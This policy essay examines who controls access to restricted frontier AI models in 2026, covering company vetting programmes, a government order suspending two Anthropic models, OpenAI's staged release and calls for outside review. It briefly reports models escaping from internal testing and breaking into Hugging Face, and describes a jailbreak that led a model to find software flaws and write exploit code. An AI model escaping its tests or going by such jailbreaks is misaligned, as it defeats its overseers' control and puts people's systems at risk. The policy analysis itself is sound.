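Anthropic, OpenAI and Google write the rules for their own restricted programmes and judge the applicants, and each makes money from the models it restricts. In June 2026 the American government also began to decide who gets access. It forced Anthropic to switch off two models, then helped decide which of OpenAI's customers could use another model.

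### Safety or business?

Critics suspect companies of withholding models partly to advertise them. David Sacks, an investor who co-leads President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, complained that Amodei had come to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon called Mythos". But he conceded that there was some truth in the warning, in remarks quoted in AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

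Alarming people has not hurt Anthropic's value. In May, a month after it withheld Mythos Preview, investors valued the company at $965 billion. It went public in November, and Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that its shares rose roughly 7% when trading opened after Amodei announced that month's delay. At the May valuation, a 7% rise would be worth about $68 billion. Investors may therefore reward restraint, but that doesn't prove Anthropic held back to please them.

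Anthropic replies that its caution is expensive. It says the 30-day retention rule "carries real costs for us with customers", and that many users complained about overly broad safeguards. In the month before Fable 5's launch, it doubled the number of people working on those safeguards by moving staff from other teams. By November it was moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to safety and security work. Publicity alone would not have required this much spending, although expensive precautions can also be good advertising.

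Withholding a model can also protect revenue. DeepMind's first restrictions on AlphaFold 3 did so fairly openly, and OpenAI counts on sales of defensive cybersecurity. The evidence that Anthropic had this motive is weaker, because it charged the same price for Mythos 5 as for Fable 5.

The last suspicion is that early access strengthens companies that are already strong. Project Glasswing's members included some of the world's largest technology companies, such as Google. Choosing them makes sense for safety, because a flaw in their products can affect billions of devices. Google also competes directly with Anthropic, so the programme was not simply a way to hold back rivals. But members get an advantage over smaller firms that sell similar products. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners are also helping Anthropic draft a standard for judging how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic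 has invited other companies to join, but the current partners will have shaped the first draft.

A company's motive for restricting a model has to be inferred from its behaviour. A company concerned with safety would restrict only the dangerous ability, admit competitors and applicants with little money on the same terms as profitable customers, and say in advance what evidence would lead it to lift the restriction. It would also keep the restriction when a rival launched a similar product, unless that launch made the restriction pointless. A company protecting its business would be more likely to charge extra, exclude competitors and drop the restriction once it began losing sales.

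The record is mixed by these tests. Anthropic now restricts particular abilities and has admitted a competitor, but it alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI lets individuals apply, at least for the lower tier. Google's Fairwind Program is open only to Google Cloud customers. That may make monitoring easier, but it leaves out hospitals that use other cloud providers and need the same protection.

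### Who came first, and who had to wait

Anthropic began the programme in April with large, mostly American firms and organisations that maintain critical software, then expanded it to more than fifteen countries in June. The programme did little for organisations that mainly use software written by others, such as small banks, or for people who work alone.

Anthropic now takes applications, but it still offers Mythos 5.2 only to vetted organisations, so volunteer maintainers and independent researchers have difficulty getting access.

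A White House executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to make security tools easier to get for "rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities". Where appropriate, these tools could include the most advanced AI models.

CISA may struggle to do this. *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), from the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, notes that the administration had cut the agency's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. The order also provided no new money. In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, said it was unclear how agencies would pay for the expanded services. The order is meant to help rural hospitals, but they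 still have no obvious person to contact.

Foreign governments have even less assurance of access. Britain's AI Security Institute helped Anthropic test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. Three days after the launch, the American government barred all foreigners from using the model.

### June 2026: the government steps in

The executive order of 2 June, meant to set up an orderly process, gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models", a category based on hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency would use a classified test to decide which models qualified. Developers would give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing such a model to other trusted partners, and would choose those partners together with the government.

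In the order's text, the 30 days come before even the vetted partners get the model, so the public could wait much longer, although some news reports described the period as 30 days before public release. According to the Brennan Center, an earlier draft allowed 90 days, but Trump rejected it because he feared it would stifle innovation. The final order states that nothing in its section on releasing models authorises a mandatory licence.

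The framework did not exist when Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the date several times and heard no objection. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes what happened next.

On Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, phoned officials about a report by its researchers, who had found a way past Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies also called the administration. On Friday morning, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to an Anthropic source, the government then gave the company 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without explaining the threat.

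The formal order arrived at 5.21 that afternoon. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order used export controls, the rules on sending sensitive technology abroad, to bar every foreign national from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so by about ten o'clock it had cut off everybody.

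A ban based on nationality was a poor fit for the danger. If the jailbreak was dangerous, an American criminal could use it as easily as a foreign one, yet the order left Americans free to use the model. It excluded allied governments and foreign companies defending their own networks.

The administration said it feared hostile users could get past the safeguards. A person familiar with its thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. An official added that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration, to make sure the government's own national security systems were well enough protected.

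Anthropic objected that the jailbreak revealed nothing dangerous. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model the company tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration. If so, Amazon's researchers got nothing from Fable that they couldn't have got from other models.

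Anthropic ran those tests itself, but outside experts largely agreed with the company. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and found the government's response "way out of line" with it. She said the researchers had asked the kind of questions that defenders normally ask. Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford University, said almost nobody in the industry saw a factual basis for the order.

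The government still had a reason to investigate, because one way past the safeguards can lead to others that nobody has yet demonstrated, but it had a much weaker reason to shut the model down within hours. Anthropic warned that treating every narrow jailbreak this way would essentially halt new releases across the industry, since no company can prevent all such jailbreaks.

Access returned in stages. According to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026), the Commerce Department allowed Mythos 5 back on 26 June for "certain trusted partners", a group of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Fable 5, which had more safeguards, remained unavailable to everyone. The government had in effect adopted the companies' own approach of allowing a dangerous ability if the user is trustworthy.

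The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after it became unavailable. Many of Glasswing's partners, including the international ones, were still waiting for access to Mythos 5.

As part of the settlement, Anthropic promised designated agencies earlier access to its most important new models and their safeguards, help from its technical staff, and computing power for their own research. It also promised to tell them promptly about serious jailbreaks. Bove (2026) notes in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Investors were unlikely to welcome the risk that the government could turn off its best products again.

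### Twenty customers for GPT-5.6

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned. It had planned an open launch, but at the government's request it started with about 20 customers, whom it did not name. The limit covered the flagship model, Sol, and two cheaper ones, Terra and Luna. OpenAI said it proposed names and the government gave feedback (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*).

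By OpenAI's own standards, Sol didn't need such a limit because it had not reached the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability. In tests on the browsers Firefox and Chrome, it found the beginnings of an exploit but never produced a working one. However, OpenAI said that unforeseen risks remained, especially if people combined Sol with other tools, and gave this as a reason for a phased release.

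OpenAI said it did not want this kind of government process to become "the long-term default", because the process kept the best tools from ordinary users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It went along because it thought this was the quickest way to a broad release. The objection is fair. OpenAI's own vetting also keeps some defenders waiting, but it restricts particular abilities, while the government's list kept almost everybody from the whole model, even for routine tasks such as spreadsheet work.

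The Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, evaluated GPT-5.6, and Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. On 8 July, 12 days after the preview began, the administration approved a general launch.

### Is this licensing?

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, an American think tank, argues that the United States now licenses its most powerful AI models without admitting it. He says a series of steps together let the president set the standards, choose the early users and decide when the public gets a model, though no single step created a licence. Congress never explicitly granted this authority. The framework may be voluntary on paper, but after June every developer knew what could happen if it refused a request.

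The Congressional Research Service says the executive order stops short of formal licensing. A developer that declines to take part seems to break no law. The Brennan Center adds that a company could apparently release a model after 30 days even if officials still objected, but would risk legal and financial retaliation.

Conner's description fits what happened in June better. Anthropic could not restore its models, and OpenAI did not launch its own, until officials agreed. This was also a poor form of licensing, because it lacked the published criteria and the way to appeal that an ordinary licence has. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, also describes an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules, so the criticism doesn't come only from the president's opponents.

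Secret rules make favouritism possible and hard to detect. Conner imagines an administration that approves the Republican Party as an early user before an election but refuses the Democrats, or that delays one company's model while clearing one from a rival in which the president's family has invested. Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. He would let a president restrict a model temporarily, but only with public disclosure, court review and perhaps a power for Congress to overrule the decision.

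The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare, 2026) that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covers or whether it stops companies from sharing those models with foreign governments. In early November, the administration was refusing to release any information about the framework, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, 2026).

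By December the restrictions imposed in June had ended. The public could use newer versions of both Fable and GPT, and Anthropic was vetting organisations for Mythos 5.2 through its own programmes. But because the framework is still secret, an organisation denied early access to a new model can't tell whether the company or the government made the decision.

### Models that stay inside the company

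Staff at an AI company can usually use its best model well before anyone else. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Stix, Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems, expect this to continue with the most advanced systems. They call internal use a key source of both benefits and risks.

Most Anthropic employees had access to a Mythos-class model more than three months before the public did. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton uses a chart from the testing organisation METR that dates Anthropic's internal models by when most employees could use them. An early version of Mythos Preview appears in late February 2026. Anthropic announced the model in April, and the public got its first model of that class on 9 June.

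A model can be dangerous even if it is never released to customers. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) warned that employees might misuse a model, or that it might act against its developers' wishes. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were being tested internally, and Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #78*, report escapes from testing at Anthropic as well.

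In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, published by the Brennan Center, Amos Toh (2026) argues that safeguards have to cover risky internal uses as well as public releases. The executive order counts the government's 30 days back from the date a company plans to give a model to trusted partners, but a company that keeps a model for its own research has no such date. It can ask officials to assess a model still under development, but it doesn't have to.

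The June export controls barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the two models but let their American colleagues continue using them. Nationality was the wrong reason to restrict access within the company, because it has no bearing on whether a model escapes from a test.

One remedy would tie internal use to public release. Brinton proposes that companies do their research only with models they have released to the public. *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026) suggests that no model should help build its successor until the public has had access to it for at least 90 days. Patel expects this to help companies find and correct faults in their models' behaviour. Amodei has proposed a similar waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days for a significantly more powerful model, but without requiring its release. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version.

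Patel's rule would show the public what companies are working with and discourage them from keeping a powerful model secret. It would also give a company in a hurry a strong reason to release a model before its safeguards were ready. The company could release a version with its dangerous abilities blocked, as Anthropic did with Fable, but its staff might be using a less restricted version that the public had never tried. For a model with dangerous abilities, a waiting period during which independent testers have full access seems safer.

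### Proposals for outside review

Several proposals would subject internal models to some outside scrutiny. METR wants companies to publish how they decide whether to build larger models, disclose dangerous capabilities and protect employees who report problems. Amodei has asked lawmakers to require risk assessments of internal training runs, independent audits, and evaluators inside each company with access similar to an employee's. The Brennan Center points out that only Congress can create and fund an independent authority to test advanced models and possibly license them.

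Toh and Jain would go further and take decisions about who qualifies for access away from developers. They divide AI systems into three tiers, for learning, exploration and frontier work. Each system would be assessed on its capability, autonomy, field and intended use, and the highest tier indicated by any of these would apply. Independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, would set the tiers and the conditions of access, and only vetted organisations could use frontier systems.

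This would remove the companies' conflict of interest, but the tiers are too broad for the models of late 2026. Fable 5.2 is among the most capable models in the world, so it would fall in the top tier and the public would lose access to it, even though its classifiers block much of the most dangerous work it could do. An independent body would do better to judge each ability separately, as the companies already do.

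Reviewers also need an agreed way to judge a jailbreak. The standard that Anthropic is drafting with its partners would score each one on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attacker needs, and how easily people can find it. Amazon's jailbreak would score low on what it adds, because weaker models could do the same work. It might score high on low effort and ease of discovery, because by Anthropic's account it essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The standard therefore needs a rule for combining the scores. If they were added up, an easy but harmless trick could look as serious as a difficult and dangerous one.

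Most of these proposals concern the model or its developer, and would do little for a small security firm that a company has refused access. Without waiting for a law, companies could publish their criteria and the number of applicants they accept and refuse, by country and size. They could also give reasons for each refusal and let someone with no stake in sales hear appeals. The published figures would be better evidence of a company's motives than its share price, because they would show whether it admits small defenders and competitors on the same terms as its largest customers.
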